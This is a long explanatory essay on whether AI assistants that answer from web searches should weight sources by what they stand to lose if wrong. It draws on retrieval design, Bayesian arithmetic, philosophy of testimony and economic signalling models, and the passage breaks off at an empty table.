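# Should Language Models Weight Sources by Their Reputational Stakes?

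## What are reputational stakes, and where would a model use them?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer many questions by searching the web and writing from what they find. When web pages disagree, or when nobody can check them, an assistant has to decide which to rely on. One proposal is to give more weight to sources that have more to lose. A newspaper that prints a false figure may lose readers or face a lawsuit, while an anonymous account can start again under a new name. A source's reputational stakes in a claim are the trust, income, career or legal safety it would lose if the claim proved false.

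Suppose a user asks how many space heaters a manufacturer has recalled. Reuters has reported 40,000, while five little-known websites have reported 400,000. A simple count of sources favours the larger figure. However, Reuters sells its reports to other news organisations and its handbook commits it to correcting errors promptly and openly (Poynter, 2018), whereas the five sites could quietly delete their pages.

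The case is invented, but real recalls have been misreported in similar ways, sometimes by a news agency. The Associated Press' *Correction* (2014) corrects a list of air bag recalls that had included 133,221 older General Motors cars. The agency had relied on a statement from the US highway safety regulator, which later cut the number to about 10,000. Several clickbait sites, meanwhile, presented a year-old recall of 560,000 toys as breaking news, according to That's Nonsense's fact-check *Are millions of children in danger from Easter Egg recall?* NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has identified 3,006 AI content farms, which typically have generic names such as Times Business News and publish dozens of articles a day.

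The six reports may also be less independent than they look. News sites paste in agency stories, and Poynter notes that a later correction sometimes appears only on the agency's own site, so the five sites could be repeating an old Reuters error. Both figures could also be right if they cover different places. In its *Clarification* of a story about more than 500,000 recalled child car seats, the Associated Press added that the recall covered only the United States. For many American products, it is simpler to check the Consumer Product Safety Commission's website, where the commission posts recalls, most recently in a batch announced on December 3 (CPSC, 2026).

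### Reputation, stakes, track record and popularity

"Reuters is more reliable" could mean several things, including that Reuters has a better reputation. A source's reputation is what others believe about its honesty and competence. In *Wiser Together*, the philosopher Dominik Jarczewski (2025) treats reputation as a way to save effort. Someone who cannot judge art historians can still ask the one her friends regard as an expert, because the community has already assessed that person.

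A source's reputational stakes vary with the claim it makes. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2015), in *Reputation in the Information Age*, argues that the promise and threat of a *change* in reputation press people to be trustworthy. Some false claims threaten a much larger change than others. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Bounded Distrust*, gives the example of a liberal who distrusts Fox News but believes its report of a mass shooting at a stadium. Slanted coverage brings complaints from people who complain anyway, while inventing a shooting would cause a giant scandal and might close the channel. The outlet's general reputation is the same in both cases, and only the stakes differ. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *On Bounded Distrust*, accepts the core idea but warns that working out how much a source would suffer for a particular lie is a difficult skill.

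A track record is the measured share of a source's past checkable claims that were true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose work Jarczewski builds on, lists it among five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts. The other four are the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise such as credentials, and their interests and biases. Reputational stakes fit best under interests and biases. Jarczewski considers track record the only reasonably safe and accessible test for a novice, though compiling one takes work.

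Popularity is the size of a source's audience, and researchers sometimes use it as a proxy for reputation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, an experiment on how language models choose between conflicting sources, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used newspaper circulation and follower counts as features of "reputed credibility". But a source can attract a large audience by entertaining people. In *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, a history of how newspapers came to check facts, Szegőfi and Heintz argue that fact-checking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a newspaper's success.

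The four come apart in cases like these. The guru is Jarczewski's example, and the rest are hypothetical.

| Source | Reputation | Stakes in the claim | Track record | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist who has logged recalls carefully for ten years under a pseudonym | Almost none | Low | Excellent | Low |
| A famous tabloid that often prints false stories | Poor | Low, since readers expect errors | Poor | High |
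| A new manufacturer filing a recall notice with a regulator | None yet | High, if a false filing would bring a fine | None yet | Low |
| A guru revered by a secluded sect | Supreme within the sect | Low, since followers cannot check the answers | Poor | High within the sect |

A model that weighted sources by stakes alone would overlook the hobbyist, who is usually right. If it used reputation instead, it would overlook the manufacturer too.

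### How an assistant answers from the web

Engineers call the underlying method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A system fetches documents, and a language model writes its answer from them. Products differ in detail, but they work roughly as follows.

1. Search. The model first determines whether the question needs a search at all. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, lists recent events and current prices among the triggers. The model then writes queries. ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search provider, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*. Google uses what it calls query fan-out, in which a question about a weedy lawn also triggers searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.
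2. Ranking. In the standard design, which *TrustRAG* (2026) sets out formally, an encoder turns the query and each document into a list of numbers, or vector. The system measures the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and each document's vector, then keeps the few documents with the highest scores. This measures closeness of meaning, so a false page about the heater recall can score as well as a true one. Google's AI features instead rely on its ordinary search ranking.
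3. Reading. Software places the selected text in the model's context window, the material that the model can draw on while it writes. Newer Claude models can first run code that filters out irrelevant results.
4. Resolving conflicts. If the pages give both 40,000 and 400,000, the model faces a knowledge conflict: a case in which retrieved documents, or a document and the model's memory, disagree on a fact. The standard design has no separate component for settling it. The model settles it, well or badly, in the course of writing.
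5. Writing. The model generates an answer from the question and the selected documents together.
6. Citing. The system attaches links. OpenAI includes them in the text by default, and Anthropic adds up to 150 characters of the cited passage.

### Where source weight can enter

A system can first weight sources when it chooses which pages to use. A developer who builds on Claude can supply a list of web domains to allow or block, which gives some sources no weight at all. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) describes a graded version, which multiplies each document's similarity score by a reliability number for its type of source. To illustrate, a page with a similarity score of 0.9 from a source type rated 0.5 would get a final score of 0.45. It would rank below a page with a similarity score of 0.6 from a type rated 0.8,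 which would get 0.48. On 120 health documents, the method raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. The gain is large, but the test was small and made easier by labels that identified the low-credibility sources in advance, which somebody would have to produce for the open web.

Some sources also gain weight here without anyone choosing it. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier audits which found that traditional search engines draw their news heavily from a few popular outlets, so an assistant built on such an engine may favor those outlets too. Limits on access can have the opposite effect. CyberScoop's commentary *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* argues that models cite what is available, while many leading American outlets charge for access or block AI tools. In the recall case, the model might never receive the Reuters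 story.

Operators who want control over quality can restrict the assistant to a curated collection. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that such a service can trust its sources but cannot cover every question. Filtering this early also hides disagreement between sources. If the five small sites never reach the assistant, it will have no indication when the agency is wrong.

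A model can next weight sources when it settles a conflict between them. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, observes that developers do not typically expect retrieval-based models to distrust what they retrieve. In preliminary tests, one popular chatbot denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news, an official source. Schlichtkrull proposes giving the model a short background check on each outlet, covering details such as its owners, funding and failed fact-checks. These checks mostly concern an outlet's track record and interests, and have little to do with its fame. Models also have source preferences, which are tendencies to favour a claim because of the name attached to it.

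Finally, a model can use reputational stakes when it words its answer. An assistant can write "40,000", or it can write that Reuters reports 40,000 while several smaller sites report ten times as many. The second answer leaves part of the weighing to the reader. Readers take shortcuts too. In a study that the Columbia Journalism Review describes, participants scanned an assistant's citations for names such as CNN and the *New York Times*. If an assistant picks a page for its famous name and the reader then believes the answer because of that name, the name has counted twice as evidence.

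### When stakes are evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what a source's stakes would have to do to deserve weight. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. For a report from a single source, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

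The prior odds are the odds before the report, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a website reports that a company has recalled a heater, and the odds of a recall were 1 to 4 before the report. If the site would publish such a report 60% of the time when the recall was real and 3% of the time when it was not, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20. The posterior odds are then 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%.

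If fear of a lawsuit makes the site check its stories, the 3% might fall to 1%. If it still publishes 60% of real recalls, the ratio rises to 60 and the probability to about 94%. But fear can also make the site publish fewer real recalls. If it now reports only 20% of them, the ratio is 20 divided by 1, the same as before the threat of a lawsuit, and its report deserves no more belief than it did then. The site has just as much to lose in both cases, but the stakes affect how much its report should be believed only if they change the likelihood ratio.

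Reputational stakes also cannot prevent every kind of error. They may deter lies and careless mistakes, but they could hardly have corrected the General Motors figure before publication, because the Associated Press based its report on the regulator's list, and the regulator had the number wrong.

The philosopher Michele Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) sets a similar condition. It proposes explicit norms for how AI systems should treat testimony, meaning statements by others that a hearer may rely on. One norm gives extra credit to a speaker who loses something by speaking, such as a tobacco executive who admits that smoking is harmful, but only when the loss is real and gives a reason to trust the speaker. The executive loses something by making the statement at all, whereas reputational stakes are what a speaker stands to lose by being wrong. The same test applies to reputational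 stakes, which earn no credit if they have no bearing on the speaker's reliability.

### A weak and a strong form of the proposal

In the weak form of the proposal, the model adjusts the likelihood ratio using the source's reputational stakes, track record and access to the facts, along with any independent evidence. In the strong form, stakes alone set the weight, and the model believes the source with the most to lose if it is wrong.

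Under the strong form, the assistant in the recall case answers 40,000 without checking further. Under the weak form, it initially trusts Reuters more, but still looks for the regulator's notice and checks whether the five sites copied one another and whether both figures cover the same countries. If the notice gives 400,000, an assistant using the weak form drops Reuters's figure immediately. One using the strong form must first show that the regulator has more to lose than Reuters, which seems the wrong question when the notice itself is available.

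Loi and Jarczewski are both closer to the weak form. Loi objects to mechanical crediting rules because what a source risks by making a statement varies with the setting. Jarczewski calls reputation fallible evidence that other evidence can defeat, but adds that it is sometimes the only evidence anyone has. The two forms would give much the same answer in that situation, but they differ when better evidence is available, as it often is to an assistant with a search tool.

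The strong form is attractive because it requires one judgement instead of many, but even that judgement is hard to make. An assistant cannot see what Reuters would lose over a wrong figure for heaters. It sees a reputation proxy, an observable sign such as a brand name or a web address. A rule meant to reward sources with much to lose could therefore end up rewarding familiar names, which would help the tabloid but not the unknown manufacturer facing a fine.

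## When is it reasonable to believe a source one cannot check?

Almost everything a person knows about history, science or distant places comes from testimony, and few people check it. An assistant is in a similar position when it cannot find a regulator's notice and has only a Reuters report that conflicts with five small websites. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, explaining how people learn from what others tell them "has proven to be a difficult task". Philosophers disagree about what a hearer must know about a speaker beforehand, and therefore about how much reputation matters.

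### Hume and Reid

David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), treated testimony as a kind of evidence from experience. He argued that people trust reports because they have usually found that reports match the facts. He explained this match by saying that experience shows people to have fairly good memories, to be commonly inclined to tell the truth, and to feel shame when caught in a falsehood. The point about shame is an early version of the case for weighting sources by their reputational stakes.

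Hume returns to reputation when he describes the witnesses needed to establish a miracle. They would have to be numerous, sensible, educated and honest, with enough reputation to have "a great deal to lose" if anyone detected a lie. The event would also have to be so public that detection was unavoidable. A witness's reputation gives little assurance without a real chance of exposure. Hume's example is Alexander, an ancient false prophet who began his career in remote Paphlagonia, where people had no way of getting better information. Hume thinks the philosophers in Athens would soon have exposed him.

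A source's good reputation cannot make an incredible story believable. Hume quotes a Roman saying about Cato, a politician famous for his integrity: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." Bayes' rule gives the same result. If a report is 20 times more likely when the story is true than when it is false, it raises odds of 1 to 1,000 only to 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2%.

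On Hume's view, an assistant should trust a kind of source to the extent that such sources have proved right before. It reads far more reports than any person could, but to judge their sources it also needs later evidence showing which reports were true.

Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and professor, answered Hume in 1764 by arguing that people are born with a "principle of credulity", a disposition to believe what others tell them. In the passage quoted on the teaching page *T. Reid's argument*, he reasons that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience. But small children, who have the least experience, trust the most, and they become more careful only after they encounter deceit.

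Reid's argument explains where trust comes from, but people could be born too trusting. Reid's followers therefore compare testimony with perception. People rely on their eyes without first proving them reliable. If people are also naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe one another and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy, they may rely on testimony in the same way. The comparison works less well for a language model because its readiness to accept a document comes from training, and software with no disposition to tell the truth may have written the document.

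### Must a hearer have reasons for trust?

Philosophers call Hume's successors reductionists, because they reduce testimony to perception, memory and inference. A reductionist holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. Anti-reductionists, following Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless there is evidence that the statement is false or likely to be false.

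C. A. J. Coady, an anti-reductionist, raised the best-known objection to the reductionist view. Suppose a hearer wants to establish that people generally tell the truth. To confirm what Alice said, the hearer may need Bill's word, and to confirm that Bill is truthful, she may need Carly's. The checking either goes in a circle or never ends. She could check some facts herself, but nobody has time to verify enough medicine, history and biology to show that testimony is generally reliable.

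Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that this project looks hopeless but replies that a hearer can do without it. The hearer only has to judge whether one speaker is trustworthy about one statement. For Fricker, a trustworthy speaker is sincere and competent, where competence means that if she sincerely made this statement on this occasion, it would be true. Hearers often notice insincerity in a speaker's manner, even when they cannot name the signs. They also know which subjects people usually get right. A stranger who mentions what she had for breakfast deserves belief unless something seems wrong. On harder subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

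Under Fricker's distinction, a listener in conversation could reasonably trust by default someone who said the cord on her own heater had melted, but not someone who said the manufacturer had recalled 400,000 heaters. A reader who finds the same claims on a forum cannot see the writer's face or hear her voice. Fricker also defends default trust only because nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere, and this may well be false of anonymous product reviews.

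Critics reply that Fricker makes knowledge too hard to get. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, although she knows nothing about the stranger or about local honesty. Small children lack the experience to assess their parents. Some philosophers add that people are bad at telling when a statement is false, according to experiments in social psychology. The reductionist Tim Kenyon answers the tourist example by arguing that context supplies more evidence than it seems to. The tourist might reasonably assume, for instance, that people know their own streets. Fricker later exempted young children from the requirement.

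The main objection to anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence against the report, so default trust would allow her to believe it. But she has no idea whether aliens keep diaries, write fiction or use English words as we do. Some anti-reductionists respond that a hearer must also stay alert for signs of trouble. Fricker thinks this response concedes the reductionist's point, since a duty to watch for untrustworthiness is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker.

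Lackey's own view combines elements of both sides. The hearer needs some reasons, but only enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

An assistant reading an unsigned web page is in much the same position as the reader of the notebook, which favours asking for reasons to believe it. Finding reasons is also easier for an assistant, which can look up a website's owner in seconds, than for a tourist, who cannot research every passer-by. But Coady's regress is worse for an assistant than for a person, because what the assistant finds about the owner is more testimony, as is most of what it learned in training. Apart from calculations it can run and data it can inspect, it has little independent evidence to start from. Strict reductionism would leave it believing almost nothing, so something like Lackey's mixed view seems more workable.

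### Does taking responsibility put a reputation at stake?

The discussion so far has treated a speaker's statement as evidence, much like a thermometer reading. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran (2005) argues that telling someone something gives them a different kind of reason to believe it. The speaker takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and the hearer relies on that assurance. A man who walks to the fridge to get a beer gives his guest evidence that there is beer in it, but if he tells the guest so, he also takes responsibility for the claim.

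Edward Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust. Suppose a woman tells a man who needs the time that it is noon. He slights her if he thinks she has given him no reason to believe it. He would not necessarily slight her if he had merely overheard her telling someone else. If he accepts her invitation and someone challenges his belief, he can hold her accountable for producing a reason, and if she has none, she has wronged him by misleading him.

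Lackey objects to this view with the case of an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn, who knows the friend as well as you do, overhears. The friend assured only you, yet Evelyn's belief seems as reasonable as yours. If so, it is hard to see how the assurance made your belief more reasonable.

The philosopher Peter Graham reconstructs Moran's answer in a review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Only the person addressed gains a right to complain, but anyone who knows about that right can draw a conclusion from it. Only the police may enforce a speed limit, but every driver can expect others to keep roughly to it. In the same way, both you and Evelyn can reason that the friend would not have risked a complaint without good grounds.

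Assurance is different from reputational stakes, although the two look similar when described this way, because the hearer infers honesty from what the speaker would lose by being dishonest. Someone who gives a stranger directions under a false name and then leaves town for good has taken responsibility for the directions but has almost no reputation at stake. Conversely, a scientist may lose her standing over a false entry in a private notebook that she never showed to anyone. Responsibility is what the speaker owes the hearer. It is separate from the losses the speaker can expect, which may come from people who never heard the original statement.

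The speaker's expected loss seems to matter most in deciding what to believe. A right to complain gives a liar little reason to stop if nobody can use it. It may still influence a conscientious speaker, who dislikes letting people down, but then the hearer needs some evidence that the speaker is conscientious.

An assistant is usually in Evelyn's position, because publishers write for readers in general. On Hinchman's account, the assistant must treat most pages as ordinary evidence. Moran's account lets an overhearer rely on the publisher's accountability, but only if an identifiable person or company is accountable. Reuters is such a company, but an unsigned page on a content farm may have no such person or company behind it.

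### Five kinds of evidence about rival experts

Alvin Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that the right view of default trust, whatever it is, gives no guidance when two speakers contradict each other. A hearer may have some right to believe each speaker but cannot reasonably believe both. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence meant to help a novice choose between them without becoming an expert.

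The novice can first listen to the experts' arguments. She may be unable to judge their technical premises, but she can notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman considers this real but inconclusive evidence of expertise, and warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. Fluency is even weaker evidence on the web now that language models can produce it on demand. However, a model is often less of a novice than Goldman's layperson. It may be able to follow a technical argument and find any mistake in it, in which case the argument's source matters less.

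Next, the novice can count how many other experts agree. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that extra voices sometimes add nothing. Let H be the claim, X the event that one source endorses it, and Y the event that a second source does too. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is:

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

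The first bracket is the weight of the first source alone, and the second is the factor by which the second source multiplies it. Suppose the first bracket is 20, and the second source is a website that copies 80% of the first site's stories, whether they are true or false. The second bracket is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, and the total stays at 20. If the website calls the manufacturer before copying, and so repeats 80% of the true stories but only 10% of the false ones, the second bracket is 8 and the total rises to 160. The second source therefore adds weight even if it is not completely independent, as long as it is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

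A guru's thousand obedient followers add no support to the guru's word, because they would agree with whatever the guru said. Goldman draws the same conclusion about a case in which creationists outnumber evolutionary scientists. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another.

Goldman's third kind of evidence is what other experts think of the two rivals, including any degrees and accreditations those experts have awarded them. Reputation is evidence of this kind. Goldman distinguishes a reputational expert, who is widely believed to be an expert, from someone who actually knows a great deal. A reputation sums up many people's opinions, so the formula for copied reports applies to it too. If a thousand readers admire a newspaper because they have heard that others admire it, their admiration is little more evidence than that of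 the first few. A poor reputation can also reflect prejudice, which philosophers discuss as epistemic injustice.

The fourth consideration is a source's interests and biases, which include its reputational stakes. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap could arise because companies choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Goldman also describes an expert witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire. Her reputation with those lawyers depends on giving strong testimony for the defence, so protecting it gives her a reason to overstate. An assistant therefore has to consider whose good opinion a source needs, as well as how much reputation it has to lose.

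Finally, Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present answer can still judge some past ones, because many claims become easy to check with time. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who could never have diagnosed a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Experts who prove themselves this way can then vouch for others, including the people they trained.

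Fricker argues that a hearer can better judge whether a speaker is trustworthy now by working out why they made this particular statement than by relying on their past accuracy. She considers a speaker's record useful, but thinks the explanation should take priority when the two conflict. Her argument supports considering stakes, since what a speaker stands to gain or lose is often part of the explanation. For example, a usually accurate company may still mislead people about a defect that could bankrupt it.

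Fricker and Goldman can both be right, but about different hearers. Fricker describes a hearer who can watch and question the speaker. An assistant has to guess at a publisher's motives from outside, but it may be able to look up a hundred of the publisher's old stories and check whether they proved accurate. Where such a record exists, Goldman's ranking seems better for an assistant. Stakes are more useful when the source is new, or when it has an incentive to mislead that it did not have when making earlier claims.

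### Vigilance and the path of a reputation

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Some assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Others assess the content, mainly by comparing it with what the hearer already believes. On this account, people can trust others while staying vigilant, because this vigilance runs in the background and takes effort only when something seems wrong.

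How well human vigilance works is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Sperber among those who offer empirical arguments against the view that people are poor at spotting false testimony. A language model does not acquire this vigilance simply by learning human language, so developers have to train or build an equivalent. It is useful for them to distinguish between checking the source and checking the content. In the recall case, checking the content would mean comparing 400,000 with the number of heaters the company has ever sold. If it has sold only 100,000, the 400,000 figure is wrong whoever reports it.

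Gloria Origgi, a philosopher who co-wrote that paper, has made the strongest case for reputation as a guide to knowledge. When there is too much information for anyone to assess, people rely on others' evaluations to filter it. *Say goodbye to the information age* (2018) argues that a competent reader should reconstruct the "reputational path" of a claim by finding out where it came from, who passed it on and with what intentions, and what agendas the authorities that made it credible may have.

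This takes much more than recognising a respected name. For the heaters, an assistant would look for the first site to publish the 400,000 figure, see who repeated it, and try to find out why anyone trusted the original site. This is tedious for a person, but software with a search tool can do it fairly easily if the early pages are still online.

### From source to assistant to user

An assistant makes claims as well as receiving them, and its user may be unable to check what it says. Some philosophers hold that testimony can pass on knowledge only if the speaker already has it, much as a person can remember only what she knew before. If that were true, and if language models do not know anything, nobody could gain knowledge by taking an assistant's word.

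Lackey offers a counterexample to the view that speakers can pass on only knowledge they have. Stella, a creationist teacher, does not believe in human evolution but teaches it accurately from good textbooks. Her pupils seem to come to know that humans evolved, although Stella does not know it. If this is right, whether an assistant believes what it writes matters less than whether it reliably reproduces good sources.

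Even small errors in reproducing a source's reports can greatly weaken them as evidence. Take the website from earlier, which reports 60% of real recalls and publishes a false report in 3% of other cases. Suppose an assistant passes on 95% of the site's reports and, in 2% of the cases where the site has reported nothing, wrongly says it reported a recall. The user will then hear of a recall about 57.8% of the time when there was one and 4.8% of the time when there was not. The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 12 because the assistant sometimes invents a report. Real recalls are rare, so it has many chances to do this.

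Accountability can also be lost when an assistant relays a source's claim. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that a speaker can make assertions only if the people it deals with can sanction it, and that language models fail this test. An assistant that repeats a Reuters figure does not risk its own reputation the way a reporter does. The company behind it can lose customers, but a general pattern of errors is likely to hurt it more than one wrong answer about heaters. Reuters is answerable for what it published, not for an assistant's inaccurate summary of it.

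Guy Longworth (2012) notes in *Faith in Others* that a hearer might accept a claim simply to take a stand and avoid remaining neutral, although hearers more typically hope to be right. If designers reward an assistant for giving definite answers, it may accept claims just to avoid remaining neutral, while its user assumes it is aiming to be right.

Naming the source helps with some of this. Hinchman points out that when a speaker relies on someone else's word, a hearer can trust the speaker and still doubt that other person. Similarly, a user who reads that the recall covers 40,000 heaters "according to Reuters" can trust the assistant and still doubt Reuters, and she can open the story to check that the assistant reported it correctly. If she has already read the story, she can also recognize that an answer that merely repeats it gives her no new reason to believe the figure, and that the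 same answer from three other assistants that had read the same page wouldn't either.

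## Why would having a reputation to lose make a source more truthful?

Hume wanted witnesses to have a great deal to lose and a real chance of being caught if they lied. Economists and biologists have since built mathematical models of when these two conditions keep a speaker honest. Most models assume that speakers place no value on honesty itself. Many journalists and scientists do value it, so the models describe how truthful self-interest alone would make them.

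### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that takes no expense or effort to send and carries no direct penalty if false. An anonymous forum post about a recall is close to cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such talk when the speaker knows more and wants something different. In their model, the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

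Suppose a blogger knows how dangerous a heater is on a scale from 0 to 100, and readers initially consider every value equally likely. Readers want to be exactly as worried as the danger warrants, but the blogger wants them to be 10 points more worried. If readers believed any number she gave, she would add 10. Readers who understood this would subtract 10, so she would add more, and soon they could not infer the exact danger from her number.

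The blogger can still inform readers with two vague messages, "low" for dangers from 0 to 30 and "high" for anything above. Readers who hear "low" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" will guess 65. If the true danger is exactly 30, the blogger wants readers to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so either message suits her equally. She prefers "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above, so she has no reason to mislead anyone. But if she wanted readers to be 25 or more points too worried, she could not credibly tell them anything.

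Even when lying carries no penalty, statements can still be informative if the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing. A pseudonymous hobbyist who logs recalls for other heater owners has almost no reputation at stake but also little reason to mislead them, whereas a rival manufacturer posting under a false name has plenty of reason to.

Economists also study the opposite extreme, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these two approaches as the main ones in the field. Most publishers fall between the two extremes, since they can lie but may be penalized for it. Kartik (2003) shows in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk as the penalty for misreporting shrinks. So a source that faces a very small penalty deserves little more trust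 than one that faces none.

### Costly signals

A speaker can overcome the limits of cheap talk by doing something that would not be worth it for a dishonest speaker. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the classic example. Employers cannot see which applicants are productive, so they pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs a less productive applicant 1 and a more productive applicant 0.5. If employers require 1.5 units, the more productive applicant gets the education because it costs 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. The less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they do not get it.

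Employers can then identify the productive applicants by their education, even if it taught them nothing. Education here is a costly signal, meaning it is informative because it would cost a dishonest sender more than an honest one. If everyone could get the education for 0.75, everyone would, and employers would learn nothing from it.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals, called the handicap principle. On this view, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because only a healthy male can bear the burden of growing and carrying it. Biologists disputed the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990, according to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap. Zahavi went further and applied the principle to all communication, including human language and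 art. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, rejects that claim.

Honest statements need not be costly to make, as they would have to be if Zahavi were right about language. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom showed this in *Cost and Conflict in Animal Signals and Human Language* (2001) by constructing versions of the standard signalling games, including Grafen's, in which honest signals cost nothing even though sender and receiver have conflicting interests. Senders stay honest in these games because deviating would leave them worse off. Anyone testing whether a signal is reliable should therefore ask what a false one would cost the sender, which the cost of honest signals may not reveal. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) make the broader case in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

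Having a reputation to lose gives a source a reason to be truthful, much as an oath does for a witness. A witness under oath risks prosecution only by lying. Similarly, once Reuters has the facts, it can print "40,000" as easily as any other number, and its reputation suffers only if the number is wrong and somebody notices.

An expensive website alone is not enough to tell an honest publisher from a dishonest one, because both pay the designer about the same amount.

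### The honesty condition

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would deliver the quality it promised if no court could force it to. In their model, customers cannot judge quality before buying, but if the company cheats one of them, all of them know by the next period and stop buying. Losing these customers does not deter a company whose price only just covers its costs, because it would have made no profit on future sales anyway.

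A company stays honest only if it charges a premium and future premiums are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to protection money that customers pay.

The same reasoning applies to a publisher. Let r be its trust premium, the extra income it earns each period because people trust it. Let d be the value today of one unit of income next period, which is a number below 1. The publisher's future premiums are then worth:

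d × r + d² × r + d³ × r + … = d × r ÷ (1 − d)

Now suppose one false report would bring the publisher a gain of g. Readers discover the falsehood with probability p, and if they do, the premium ends for good. The publisher's expected loss is p times the value of the future premiums, so it stays honest if:

g ≤ p × d × r ÷ (1 − d)

Suppose r = 10, d = 0.9 and g = 20. The future premiums are then worth 0.9 × 10 ÷ 0.1, or 90. If readers have a 30% chance of discovering the falsehood, the expected loss from lying is 27, which exceeds the gain of 20, so the source does better by being honest. If they have a 5% chance, the expected loss is only 4.5, so the source does better by lying. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance of discovery is 20 ÷ 90, or about 22%.

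A publisher that finds one lie profitable will find the next one profitable too. At a 5% chance of discovery, it could expect to earn a total of about 207 by lying every period until readers caught it, compared with 100 by staying honest. Readers who worked this out would refuse to pay the premium. They are justified in trusting a publisher only if it gains more from honesty than from lying.

A larger reputation does not necessarily make a publisher more honest. An outlet with a hundred times the audience might have a premium of 1,000 instead of 10, but a false story would also reach a hundred times as many people and might bring in 2,000 instead of 20. Both sides of the condition grow by the same factor, so lying still pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 22%. This is a problem for the strong form of the proposal, which weights sources by stakes alone. A famous outlet may still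 be safer to trust because rivals and critics look for its mistakes, which raises p, and because it may earn more from subscribers who want accuracy than from one-time clicks.

### Storefronts and long histories

Klein and Leffler do see a use for expensive appearances. A company that spends heavily on a sign, a logo or a carpet cut to fit its shop cannot recover that money if its customers leave, so the spending works like collateral. It also suggests to customers that the company earns a premium, since otherwise it could not afford to spend so much.

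Probably the best argument for treating a lavish website as evidence is that the publisher could lose its investment if it were caught publishing errors. But if nobody finds the errors, a publisher can spend millions on its website without risking any of the money. Nor does it risk what it spent on a design it can reuse under another name, because the design keeps its value after a scandal.

A long history without scandal is also strong evidence of honesty only if readers would probably have caught any lies. Suppose a dishonest site would tell one serious lie a year. If readers catch 30% of such lies, a dishonest site has only a 0.08% chance of lasting 20 years without a scandal, so a clean history of that length is very strong evidence. If readers catch 5%, about 36% of dishonest sites would last that long. Even if every honest site survives, a clean history is then only about 2.8 times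 as likely for an honest site as for a dishonest one. An assistant should therefore give a site's age much more weight on subjects where people usually find errors, such as sports results, than on subjects where they rarely do, such as the private opinions of unnamed officials.

### When the condition fails

The table changes one assumption of the example at a time. The gain from a false report is always 20.

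| Assumption changed | Expected loss | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|
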